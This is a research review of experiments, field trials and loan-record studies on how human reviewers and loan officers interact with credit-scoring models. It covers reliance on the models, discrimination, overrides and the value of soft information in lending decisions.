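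The main strength of Green and Chen's study is that it randomly assigned who saw the score. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the score caused the lower risk estimates, and not that better judges chose to use it. Bank loan records rarely allow such a clean comparison.

The participants' files contained only the facts that the model had used, so the experiments don't test the use of soft information. The experiments also included only loans that Lending Club had granted, so they can't show whether reviewers would approve good applicants whom a lender had turned down.

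The work was much faster than at a bank. Participants in the home-improvement experiment spent about 19 minutes on 30 or 40 applications, including the instructions, while the German risk analysts handled one or two cases a day. No participant used the score for months or saw it fail on a customer they knew.

Participants in that experiment received $3 whatever they decided. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a loan task in which participants lose up to ten cents for approving a borrower who defaults and the same for refusing one who would have repaid. At a lender, a default is visible and someone may have to answer for it, but nobody learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid. This difference could make loan officers more cautious than the participants were.

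Experience may not remove the effects Green and Chen found. They cite research in which financial professionals were more susceptible than lay people to loss aversion and reminders of risk. Another experiment tested 1,411 bank and personnel professionals on a similar task.

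## An experiment with 1,411 bank and personnel professionals

EU policy treats human oversight as a safeguard against discriminatory AI, most explicitly in Article 14 of the AI Act. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested that safeguard on lending and hiring professionals. Some received advice from a model that used applicants' gender and nationality, some received advice from a model that didn't, and the rest received none. The professionals mostly ignored both models' advice, but the discriminatory model still shifted their choices towards men and Germans.

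### Applicants, models and professionals

The experiment used a repayment game in place of real loans. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. Each decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that a project would turn into 300. They could repay anything from 0 to 300 points and keep the rest. The average repayment was 108 points and the median was 100, so at least half of the applicants would have earned the lender no profit. For the hiring version, the same people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and completed 61 sums on average.

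The researchers then trained random forest models to predict who would be in the top 30% at repaying or at adding. All the models used age, education, income and an interview score. For each task, the researchers trained a discriminatory model that also used gender and nationality, and a fair model that left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 705 banking and 706 personnel professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair. Of them, 460 had no model, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a discriminatory one.

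Before choosing, everyone rated how much each characteristic mattered to them and named the type of applicant they preferred. Users of the discriminatory model read that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Users of the fair model read that it minimised the influence of both, and that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate. Both groups knew they were free to disagree with the model. For each applicant, they saw an overall grade, from −− to ++, and a grade for each characteristic. The discriminatory models gave high importance to being male and low importance to being German.

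A banker earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had repaid, converted at €4.30 per 100 points. A personnel professional earned four points for each sum that a chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points. Applicants received a bonus only if a professional picked them, so the choices had small financial consequences for both sides.

### Little reliance on either model

Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, professionals chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, the rate expected if they followed the model in one decision out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine (10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%). They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

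The professionals also rated the two kinds of model as equally fair, even though they had read which kind they were given. Those who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to follow it than the others.

The advice did not lead to better choices either. The table shows average results for the applicants professionals chose and for those the model recommended.

| | No model | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
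|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, bankers' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid, model's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved, personnel staff's choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved, model's choices | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Bankers without a model picked applicants who repaid 109 points, about the same as the average applicant, so they did no better than chance. Most professionals would have earned more by always following the model. But a banker would have gained only about 43 cents by doing so with the discriminatory model and 33 cents with the fair one, so bankers had little reason to study the grades closely.

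Even these gains may be overstated. The applicants in the pairs came from the same 528 people whose results the researchers had used to train the models. A model can partly memorise its training cases, and the researchers did not test theirs on other people. They acknowledge that the models might perform worse on new applicants.

### How biased advice got through

Without a model, the professionals slightly favoured women. A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. They also tended to choose applicants from their own country.

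The discriminatory model shifted choices towards men and Germans. The effect on nationality is clearer, because professionals chose Italians less often when they had this model. The study's two publications differ on gender. A 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The longer report describes this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals, and calls the influence of the gender grades marginal.

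A model that people mostly ignore can still bias their decisions, because its recommendations always favor the same group. Suppose a model always recommends the man when a man and a woman are otherwise equal, and professionals follow it in one decision out of ten. In the other nine, they choose the woman 54% of the time, as before. Overall, they choose the woman in 0.9 × 54% = 48.6% of cases, so a small preference for women has become a small preference for men. Over 10,000 such decisions, 540 fewer women are chosen.

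With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, so the bias that fell was one against men. German professionals still favoured German applicants. Weak reliance on the model doesn't easily explain the change, because following a neutral model in one decision out of ten would lower the woman's chance of being chosen only from 54% to 53.6%. The instructions about discrimination may have made people more careful, or the change may be partly random, since an effect of four percentage points is hard to measure precisely.

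The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. Gaudeul and colleagues had tested whether a fair and accurate model might help a biased person discriminate more precisely. In their example, a manager hires the man unless the woman scores at least two points higher. The woman's true score is 7 and the man's is 6, so a manager who sees accurate scores hires the man. Without a model, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

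The experiment found no sign of this effect, but its participants mostly ignored the model, so they couldn't have used it to discriminate more precisely. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a lender whose staff take scores seriously.

The evidence about bankers is also more limited than one might expect from the total of 1,411, because the main estimates of the models' effect on bias combine bankers with personnel staff. Bankers without a model did not discriminate significantly by gender, nationality or age, and they gave more weight to income.

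### Algorithm aversion or obedience?

The Commission's two public summaries of the study give different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow advice from an unfair model as from a fair one. Both statements are correct, since the first describes how often people followed the advice and the second compares responses to the two models. But someone who reads only the second might wrongly conclude that the professionals followed whatever the AI recommended.

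The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This fits the usual definition, since most of them would have earned more by following the model. However, this conclusion treats earnings as the only standard. The professionals said that fairness mattered to them about as much as picking the best performers, and the instructions had warned some of them that their model could lead them to discriminate. Rejecting that model's advice could be reasonable, but the professionals rejected the fair model's advice just as often, which is harder to justify.

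The paper also concludes that people followed the discriminatory model more when it agreed with their own preferences, but the evidence for this is mixed. Stated preferences had no more influence with a model than without one. The longer report describes the discriminatory model's effect as stronger among Italian professionals in one passage and stronger among Germans in another. A simpler explanation is that most professionals chose much as they would have anyway, and the grades influenced their choices slightly.

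The professionals' main failure was treating the two kinds of model alike, even though they had been told which one they were using. Training that warns staff not to trust a model will achieve little if they already ignore it, and persuading them to trust it more would spread its bias if it discriminates.

### What professionals said in interviews

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each. Seven of them, all Italian, also joined group workshops. The report's tables give both four and nine as the number of interviewees who worked in banking. All 13 were volunteers, and the researchers chose not to count how many held each view, so the interviews can suggest explanations but can't show how common they are.

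Many participants saw themselves as representing their employer. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and they generally did not want to challenge company guidelines. One German participant from finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

This loyalty can't explain the experiment's results, because nobody in it had an employer to please. Participants could earn the most with the discriminatory model, but they did not follow it more. At a bank, where managers can reward or punish staff for their decisions, loyalty could make people follow a biased model more than they did in the experiment.

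Participants thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. The experiment gave them almost no chance to judge either. Its "interview score" was an average of five answers about the adding task, such as whether the applicant had enjoyed it. Bankers saw the same score when predicting who would repay a loan.

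The model was a random forest, which can take combinations of characteristics into account. Some participants distrusted it because they believed it judged each characteristic separately, while a person considers how they fit together. The explanations caused this misunderstanding because the researchers generated them with LIME, which approximates a model's result for one applicant as a sum of separate contributions. This made the model look simpler than it was, as the researchers acknowledge, and gave people a mistaken reason to reject its advice.

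Participants also wanted to know whether the model's advice had been right. Those in finance said they would trust a model more if they could check its past recommendations against what borrowers later did. In the experiment, they made all 12 choices without this feedback.

Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Such guidance may help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI.

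### How far a repayment game resembles lending

Every applicant in the game had 300 points and could easily repay the loan. The game therefore measured willingness to repay, while real borrowers often default because they run out of money. Experience with payslips and debts does little to help predict how generous a stranger will be, so the bankers' failure to beat chance is weak evidence about their skill at judging real applications.

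The instructions may also have made the choice seem safer than it was. Bankers read that applicants repaid between 50 and 150 points, and 120 on average. Repayments actually ranged from 0 to 300 and averaged 108, and 48 bankers received no bonus because their applicant repaid nothing.

A professional had to choose one person from each pair, whereas a loan officer can approve both applicants or neither. The results therefore can't be converted into approval rates, and a 54% chance of being chosen from a pair can't be compared with the common 0.8 threshold for the ratio of approval rates. Disagreeing with the model was also easier than at many banks, because the professionals didn't have to justify it or get a manager's consent. In this respect, they were more like the German risk analysts, who can depart from a rating, than the front-desk staff, who in effect cannot.

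The design may have drawn participants' attention to gender and nationality. Most pairs differed in one of the two, and participants had just stated which gender and nationality they preferred. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, although participants on average considered it rarely acceptable to choose someone by gender. All three groups followed the same procedure, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but the overall level of bias could differ in ordinary work.

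The fair model was fair only in that it did not use gender or nationality. The researchers first tried reweighing the training data, but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at once. They then removed the two variables, which reduced the lending model's reported accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. At a workshop with 14 specialists in AI, ethics and design, some questioned whether removing the variables guarantees fairness. As the earlier example with years at the bank showed, other data can still reflect a group difference after the characteristic is removed. The study reports the models' accuracy but no fairness measure for their recommendations, so it doesn't show how equally the fair model treated the groups.

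The results also don't establish that professionals resist models more than the public does. Members of the public in Green and Chen's experiments changed their risk estimates considerably when they saw a score, but that score was a percentage that directly answered the question. The professionals saw grades and had to choose between two people. A fair comparison would require both groups to do the same task.

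### Other experiments with bank staff

In the workshops, some professionals asked for more detailed grades, such as a scale from 0 to 100, but less detail may work better. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) builds on an experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. The experiment found that replacing the model's exact probability with a coarser signal can improve decisions if the thresholds are well chosen.

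Showing only whether a probability is above or below a threshold can help when people misread probabilities. Suppose a lender should approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A loan officer who sees 78% and 82% might approve both applicants as good risks. A signal that shows only "below 80%" or "80% or above" makes the difference clear. But applicants at 82% and 99% then look the same, so the officer can't tell which needs a closer look.

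The best threshold may also depend on the person, since a loan officer who is too cautious might need a different signal from one who approves too readily. In a follow-up experiment, Hoong and Dreyfuss calculate personal thresholds from each officer's earlier decisions and compare them with thresholds that are the same for everyone.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a large European savings bank to produce investment advice for customers, some from AI alone and some from AI together with a human banker. Yang and colleagues found that giving the banker the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice. However, these bankers were advising on investments, not deciding who should get a loan.

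## Randomised trials at working lenders

Trials at working lenders involve real loans, and random assignment helps show what caused a difference in results. A US car lender earned about 10% more on loans that a machine approved and priced than on loans its staff handled. At an Asian microloan company, reviewers who had both extra information and explanations of the model's results reduced defaults below the model's own rate. Suppliers who could adjust a model's credit lines with a slider saw fewer late payments, mainly among customers with little public information about them. These results are compatible because each trial compared different things.

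### Staff or machine at a car lender

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large lender that finances car purchases, mostly for people with poor credit. A car dealer sends a customer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. From 2013, this lender randomly assigned each application either to an underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms, or to an automated system that made both decisions by itself. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

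The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. Interest rates on the machine's loans were 0.44 points higher on average, or $44 a year on a balance of $10,000. Higher rates make repayment harder, yet the machine's default rate was 1.6 points lower than the underwriters' rate of about 23.5%. The machine's risk assessments therefore seem to have been more accurate, although part of its extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

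About 40% of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers had to estimate the future payments on them. The machine's advantage was 2.8 points on the loans that had already ended, so these estimates don't explain the result.

The machine was fairly simple. Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation whose weights came from a regression on default risk. The underwriters used guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, with the same interest rate for everyone in a tier. Part of the difference may therefore come from the formula being more precise than the guidelines, rather than from a computer replacing human judgment.

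In this trial, human underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, contrary to the common argument that humans handle difficult cases better. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 presentation of the study, the machine's profit advantage was 4.2 points for borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, and 1.8 points for other borrowers.

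The underwriters sometimes had information that the machine lacked. In a 2020 draft, Jansen and colleagues mention that dealers occasionally told the underwriters things that helped a borrower get credit. But the dealers had an interest in getting the loan approved, because they wanted to sell the car.

The underwriters' pay may also have affected their decisions. Indarte (2021), a finance researcher who discussed the study at a conference, notes that the underwriters received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter paid per contract has a reason to offer low interest rates, since a lower rate is more likely to win the borrower.

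The clearest sign of this appeared at a limit in the lender's rules. To lend a risky borrower more than 125% of the car's value, underwriters needed an exception and had to charge more. Underwriters' loans clustered just below this limit, and the borrowers there were riskier than the underwriters' other borrowers. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

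Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If so, the underwriters might do poorly on those loans because of how they are paid rather than because they lack ability, and a lender could improve their results by changing their pay. The trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The trial also had no group in which a person reviewed the machine's recommendation. The result is evidence against replacing this machine with these underwriters, but it doesn't show what would happen if they oversaw the machine.

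### A slider for credit lines

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial in which people and a model worked together. The participants were 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. The platform turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, the most the customer should owe at once.

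On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider next to each customer's recommended credit line. They could move it towards "Conservative" to lower the line or "Aggressive" to raise it. An email told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

This slider changed one customer's credit line at a time, whereas the sliders in the experiments with the public changed feature weights. It left the model, its cutoffs and any fairness limits unchanged. The trial therefore tests a convenient way to override single recommendations, not whether non-experts can choose good settings for a whole model.

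The platform didn't save the slider positions, so the researchers inferred suppliers' use of the slider from the amounts they lent. If the model recommended $50,000 and a supplier lent $65,000 or $35,000, the deviation was 30%. Before the trial, the average deviation was 51% in both groups. It then rose by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it, or by 13 points more when the researchers compared suppliers that dealt with the same customer in the same month.

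The suppliers with the slider did not noticeably change their total lending. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. To evaluate these choices, the researchers held each customer's share of the supplier's lending at its December level and tracked payments and credit scores through February. The table shows how much more each figure changed for suppliers with the slider than for those without. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

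| Customers | Deviation from the model (points) | Share of lending that became overdue (points) | Credit score from Experian (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +13.1* | −13.0* | +2.8* |
| Publicly traded | +20.9 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Private, on social media | +7.3 | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Private, not on social media | +19.4* | −17.8* | +3.9* |
| Newer customers | +23.1* | −12.3* | +1.4 |
| Older customers | +8.5 | −15.2* | +0.8 |
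| Customers with few suppliers | +12.0 | −5.1 | +0.5 |
| Customers with many suppliers | +16.7 | +24.9 | −0.8 |

Payments improved significantly only among the customers with the least public information about them, private firms with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. Suppliers without the slider did about as well with private firms that had an account and with publicly traded firms. Costello and colleagues conclude that human discretion still helps where a model has little information, and that models have taken over part of the role of lenders' personal relationships with borrowers.

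Customers with many suppliers, for whom competition was strongest, became worse risks. The increase in late payments among them is uncertain, but their scores on the platform's own model fell by a statistically significant 1.2 points. Suppliers with the slider also received more orders, and the researchers suggest that these suppliers accepted extra risk to win sales. This could be sensible, because a supplier that sells goods costing 60 for a price of 100 gains 40 if the customer pays and loses 60 if not, so by the cutoff formula it should sell to anyone with at least a 60% chance of paying. A model that predicts only late payment doesn't account for the profit on the sale.

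However, the evidence for the extra sales is weak. The paper reports a 68% increase, but this is a difference in logarithms, so orders nearly doubled compared with the other group. Such a large effect within two months, with no noticeable change in total credit, is hard to believe. The uncertainty range is also very wide, from about 4% to 270%. The data covered each supplier's total orders, so they can't show whether the contested customers placed the extra orders.

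### Did the suppliers use what they knew?

Costello and colleagues interpret the deviations as a sign that suppliers were using soft information. Suppliers had written a comment about the customer in the previous year for 18% of the loans with large deviations, compared with 6% of those with small ones. In one of these comments, a customer short of cash promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

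Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts this interpretation. If suppliers were using knowledge from years of dealing with a customer, the slider should have mattered most for long-standing customers, but the increase in deviations was almost three times as large for newer ones. The increase also appeared larger for publicly traded firms than for private ones, although the trial included so few publicly traded firms that this difference could easily be due to chance.

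Sutherland suggests that the slider worked by drawing attention to an option suppliers already had. Both groups could depart from the model before the trial and often did. The slider and the messages promoting it may have prompted staff to reconsider customers for whom they would otherwise have accepted the model's recommendation.

Costello and colleagues reply to the point about newer customers that suppliers investigate a new customer thoroughly, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. This is plausible, and both explanations can be true. A reminder can explain why people adjusted more credit lines, but adjustments made without useful information probably would not improve payments.

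Payments could also have improved without better judgment. The suppliers with the slider had moved credit towards customers with low scores. Some of those customers may just have had a bad month, and their payments would have recovered whoever lent to them. Customers who can't pay everyone may also pay generous suppliers first, as the comment about the 45-day terms suggests. In that case the larger credit line would have improved payments without the supplier predicting anything.

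The subgroup results are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. Every customer had either few or many suppliers, so the overall change in late payments should normally lie between the changes for those two groups, −5.1 and +24.9 points, but it was −13.0. The mismatch may arise because the two subgroup estimates are imprecise, but it is still a reason to have less confidence in the overall figure than its asterisk suggests.

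Costello and colleagues list several limits of their study. They followed payments for only two months after the first month with the slider, and they could not observe how closely suppliers monitored their customers or how the staff were paid. They had not registered the subgroups in advance. A later machine-learning analysis pointed to similar subgroups, but it was based on differences in deviations, not in payments. Trade credit also differs from bank lending, since these loans carry no interest and accompany a sale. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

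### When reviewers improved on a model

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested when a reviewer can improve on a model's recommendation, which the trials at the car lender and on Credit2B don't show. At a large Asian microloan company, they varied how much information the evaluators had about an applicant, whether the evaluators worked with the model, and whether the evaluators saw an explanation of its result.

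When evaluators had only the extra information or only the explanations, they did not improve on the model's decisions. When they had both, significantly fewer borrowers defaulted than when the model decided alone. The gap between men and women also narrowed.

Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking. An explanation shows the evaluator which facts the model relied on, and a fuller file contains other facts to compare them with. For example, a model might recommend denial because an applicant's income fell sharply last month. An evaluator who sees that explanation and has several years of records might notice that the income falls every winter and recovers in spring. The evaluator couldn't check whether the fall mattered without the records, and might never have looked at it without the explanation.

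This may be partly why explanations did so little in most of the laboratory experiments. In Green and Chen's first experiment, participants saw only the seven facts the model had used, so an explanation could not lead them to anything the model had missed.

The findings also complicate the case for sending borderline applications to people. Lu and Zhang suggest that the machine should handle these, while people correct its errors where the applicant's characteristics form no clear pattern. An applicant just below the cutoff, with an estimated repayment chance of 79%, may have been scored correctly, which leaves the reviewer nothing to correct. Even a mistake about this applicant costs the lender little on average. Another applicant may have a score far from the cutoff that rests on a misleading combination of facts, and that mistake can cost a lot. A lender that selects files for review only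 by their distance from the cutoff would miss it.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with four conditions: limited or rich information, each with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied between conditions.

Arizona State University's article on this experiment attributes the result to encouraging loan officers to question the AI. But in the article's interview, Lu describes changing what the officers saw, not telling them to disagree. Showing them the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective without substantially increasing the number.

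Noticing when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict its own reasons helped evaluators most. For example, the algorithm might recommend denying a loan but list a steady income and a perfect payment record among its main reasons, which suggests that something may have gone wrong with that recommendation. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when they saw such a contradiction, and their disagreement was then more likely to be right. A difference in how evaluators and the algorithm judged applications also led to disagreement, but that difference alone did not improve the results.

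Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on reviewing denials. The algorithm in the trial was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases.

Lu also describes the decisions as fairer, because the evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. This benefits applicants, but it doesn't show that groups were treated more equally. If 20 more good applicants get loans and all 20 are men, wrongful rejections fall while the gap in equal opportunity widens. The evidence about groups comes from Lu and Zhang's finding on gender. Even for gender, a lender would have to check each fairness measure separately.

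### What a human adviser changes for customers

Keeping a person involved can affect how customers respond even if it doesn't improve the decision. The savings-bank trial by Yang and colleagues tested this with investment advice. Customers could help to fund personal loans, so the advice involved judging borrowers' risk.

The researchers first had a machine-learning model produce advice, then let bankers change it. The bankers altered the kind of advice given without lowering its average quality. The researchers then gave customers visiting a branch some money to invest. Each customer made a first choice, received one of three types of advice at random, and then made a final choice. The advice came from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker working with the AI but with the advice labelled as human.

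Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, particularly for riskier investments, and earned more as a result. Mentioning the AI in the label made no significant difference. In a further online experiment, the researchers found no evidence that people thought the joint advice was better. People seemed to follow it because a human's involvement made them feel more comfortable.

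This helped the bank's customers because the advice was good, but the same comfort could harm loan applicants. If they accept a denial more readily because an employee has signed it, fewer may challenge a wrong one, even if the employee only confirmed the model's result. The trial didn't test this, and a refused applicant may react differently from a customer with money to invest.

### Why the answers differ

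| Trial | What the researchers or lender varied at random | What the trial compared |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Who handled an application | Underwriters alone and a machine alone |
| Costello and colleagues | Which suppliers had a slider | More and less encouragement to depart from a model |
| Lu and Zhang; Wang and colleagues | What evaluators saw and whether they worked with a model | People, a model, and both together |
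| Yang and colleagues | Which advice a customer received | Advice from an AI and from a banker using it |

The result at the car lender is compatible with those of Lu and Zhang, because a machine can outperform people working alone and still be improved by their corrections. The slider trial doesn't show whether suppliers outperformed the model, because it had no group that followed the model's recommendations exactly. Even the suppliers without a slider lent amounts that differed from those recommendations by about half on average.

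The people in these trials also differed in the information they had. The suppliers dealt with their customers regularly, and the microloan evaluators did better only when they had both a fuller file and the model's reasons. The car underwriters got their extra information from dealers who wanted the loan approved. Soft information is therefore more likely to help when the reviewer can check it or when its source gains nothing from an approval.

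Incentives also differed. The car underwriters were paid for each contract, so winning a loan could benefit them even when it hurt the lender. A supplier, by contrast, can itself profit from a sale to a risky customer. The same willingness to take risks can therefore be a failure of oversight at one company and a reasonable business decision at another.

### What the trials leave out

None of these trials randomly varied who chose the cutoff, feature weights, fairness measure or fairness limit. They provide evidence about people who judge single cases, but almost none about people who set the rules for all applicants.

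The trials also contain little about protected characteristics, with Lu and Zhang's result on gender the main exception. The borrowers in the slider trial were companies, and the main comparison at the car lender concerns profit and default. Indarte points out that algorithmic lending can increase racial disparities, so higher profit alone doesn't settle whether a lender should automate.

Two months of payments can't show whether the suppliers' staff would keep using the slider carefully once it was no longer new. The car lender's data cover more than six years, but its underwriters did not work with the machine, so they could not become too trusting or too suspicious of it. Records of overrides from ordinary lending can cover longer periods, but the overrides are chosen by staff rather than assigned at random.

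The hardest missing data to obtain are on rejected applicants. The researchers did not see the applications that the car lender rejected, so they can't tell how many good borrowers the machine or the underwriters turned away. Indarte adds that data on rejected applicants would also help confirm that the lender assigned applications at random. In the slider trial, the researchers could not observe refusals. As a check, they counted customers who disappeared from the data as refused, although those customers might just not have ordered anything that month.

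A lender could learn more by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally deny. But if it gains 10 on each repaid loan and loses 40 on each default, lending to 100 applicants who each have a 70% chance of repaying would cost it 500 on average, and about 30 of them would default.

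## What loan records show about human overrides

Loan records cover far more decisions than trials, and they come from ordinary work. At a Chinese lender, officers approved thousands of applicants whom an AI had recommended denying. Whether this raised or lowered profit depends on what researchers assume about the loans the AI would have made. In US mortgage lending, the denial rate is nine percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, and unequal treatment of similar applicants seems to explain at most two of those points. At a European bank that allowed no overrides, officers changed applicants' data until the model approved them.

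### What the records leave out

A lender learns about repayment only from the loans it makes. Suppose a model recommends denying 1,000 applicants, and loan officers talk to all of them and approve 100. Of those 100, 90 repay. If 500 of the 1,000 would have repaid, the model was right to rank the group low, and the officers were good at finding the exceptions. If 900 would have repaid, the model was badly wrong, and the officers did no better than someone choosing at random. The lender's records would look the same in both cases. When officers deny an applicant the model recommended approving, the lender has no repayment record to check.

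Officers may also know things the researcher doesn't. If they refuse more women than men with identical recorded data, they may be biased, or they may have seen documents or heard explanations that nobody entered in the database.

### A lender that brought loan officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Because of a legal cap on interest rates, the AI could not charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses, and it rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. The company then hired new loan officers and gave them the final say.

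The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. It suggests an amount and a rate even when it recommends denial. An officer reads its report, meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and then decides.

The study covers 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended denying 61% of them. Officers set higher credit lines than the AI suggested, averaging about 162,000 yuan compared with 127,000, and lower interest rates, averaging 14.5% compared with 18.2%. For a quarter of the loans, officers approved at least five times the amount the AI had suggested.

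Overrides on this scale come close to what the FDIC regards as having no cutoff. In effect, the officers loosened the company's lending policy one applicant at a time. Lowering the AI's cutoff might have had a similar effect, but the study has no data on that.

### How the study measures what officers added

For each loan, Chen and colleagues calculate

officer's contribution = (profit on the actual loan − profit on the AI's version of the loan) / amount borrowed

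The researchers can observe the profit from the officer's decision, but they have to estimate the profit from the AI's recommendation, because the borrower never received those terms. In their example, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933. Since the AI's credit line was half as large, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, and repaid it on the same schedule. At the AI's interest rate, the profit would have been 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

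But the borrower could have drawn the same 100,000 yuan under the AI's limit. The AI's version would then have earned 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would have been about −1%.

The officers' contribution averaged −0.5% of the amount borrowed. It was positive for 52% of loans, but the losses on the others were sometimes large. After the researchers capped extreme values, contributions ranged from −27% to 11%.

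*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a revised presentation of the study, reports an average gain of 0.2%, with gains on 57% of loans. The officers' actual profit was the same as in the earlier version, about 13,150 yuan per loan. The researchers changed the interest rate in the AI's version of the loans it recommended denying. They first used the AI's suggested rate, which was often so high that borrowers might have refused it. They now assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

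The new assumption is reasonable, but the researchers apply it only to the interest. They still use the repayment records of the applicants the AI wanted to deny. If the AI was right that these applicants were riskier, the other borrowers would have repaid more reliably and the company would have earned more. The positive average is therefore no more trustworthy than the negative one.

### What raised and lowered the officers' contribution

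The officers' written comments justifying their decisions gave Chen and colleagues a rare view of soft information. One officer noted that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another explained that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff.

The study also looks for agency problems, which arise when an employee's interests differ from the employer's. It examines cases where the officer came from the same province as the borrower, or had approved fewer loans that day than colleagues usually had by that time. A large screen in the officers' meeting room displayed everyone's progress.

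The table shows how much each factor changed the officers' contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed, when the researchers considered all the factors together. The last column assumes that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI, up to its limit. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | 2025 paper | 2026 revision | 2026 revision, same amount drawn |
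|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | +0.49* | +0.29* | +0.17 |
| Comment mentions family support | +0.79* | +0.36* | +0.13 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.24* | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.10* | −1.17* | −0.89* |
| Officer behind colleagues | −0.64* | −0.64* | −0.41* |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47* | −1.44* | −0.57* |
| Decision at a peak hour | −0.14 | −0.24* | −0.10 |

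The benefit of soft information depends heavily on the assumptions. The harm from agency problems is more consistent, although the effect of a shared home province disappears in another check that predicts the officers' actual profit directly. Of the factors in the table, only being behind colleagues and the borrower's other loans had a clear effect in every version of the analysis.

The evidence on cognitive limits is weaker than it first appears. The 2025 paper attributes a third of the variation it can explain to such limits, more than to agency problems or soft information, but nearly all of that third comes from whether the borrower had loans elsewhere. The paper treats other loans as a sign of a complex case that strains the officer, while the 2026 revision treats them as a sign of algorithm aversion. Whether a borrower has other loans doesn't directly measure the officer's state of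 mind. If people with other debts default more often, an officer who lends them more than the AI recommended will lose more, however alert the officer is.

Unfamiliar industries and the time of day are better signs of cognitive limits. The contribution was 0.6 to 0.7 points lower when officers made decisions in industries they rarely handled, and up to 0.4 points lower when they made decisions in the half hour before dinner. The dinner effect was no longer clear when the researchers considered all the factors together. Even with every factor included, the 2025 analysis explains only about 3% of the variation between loans.

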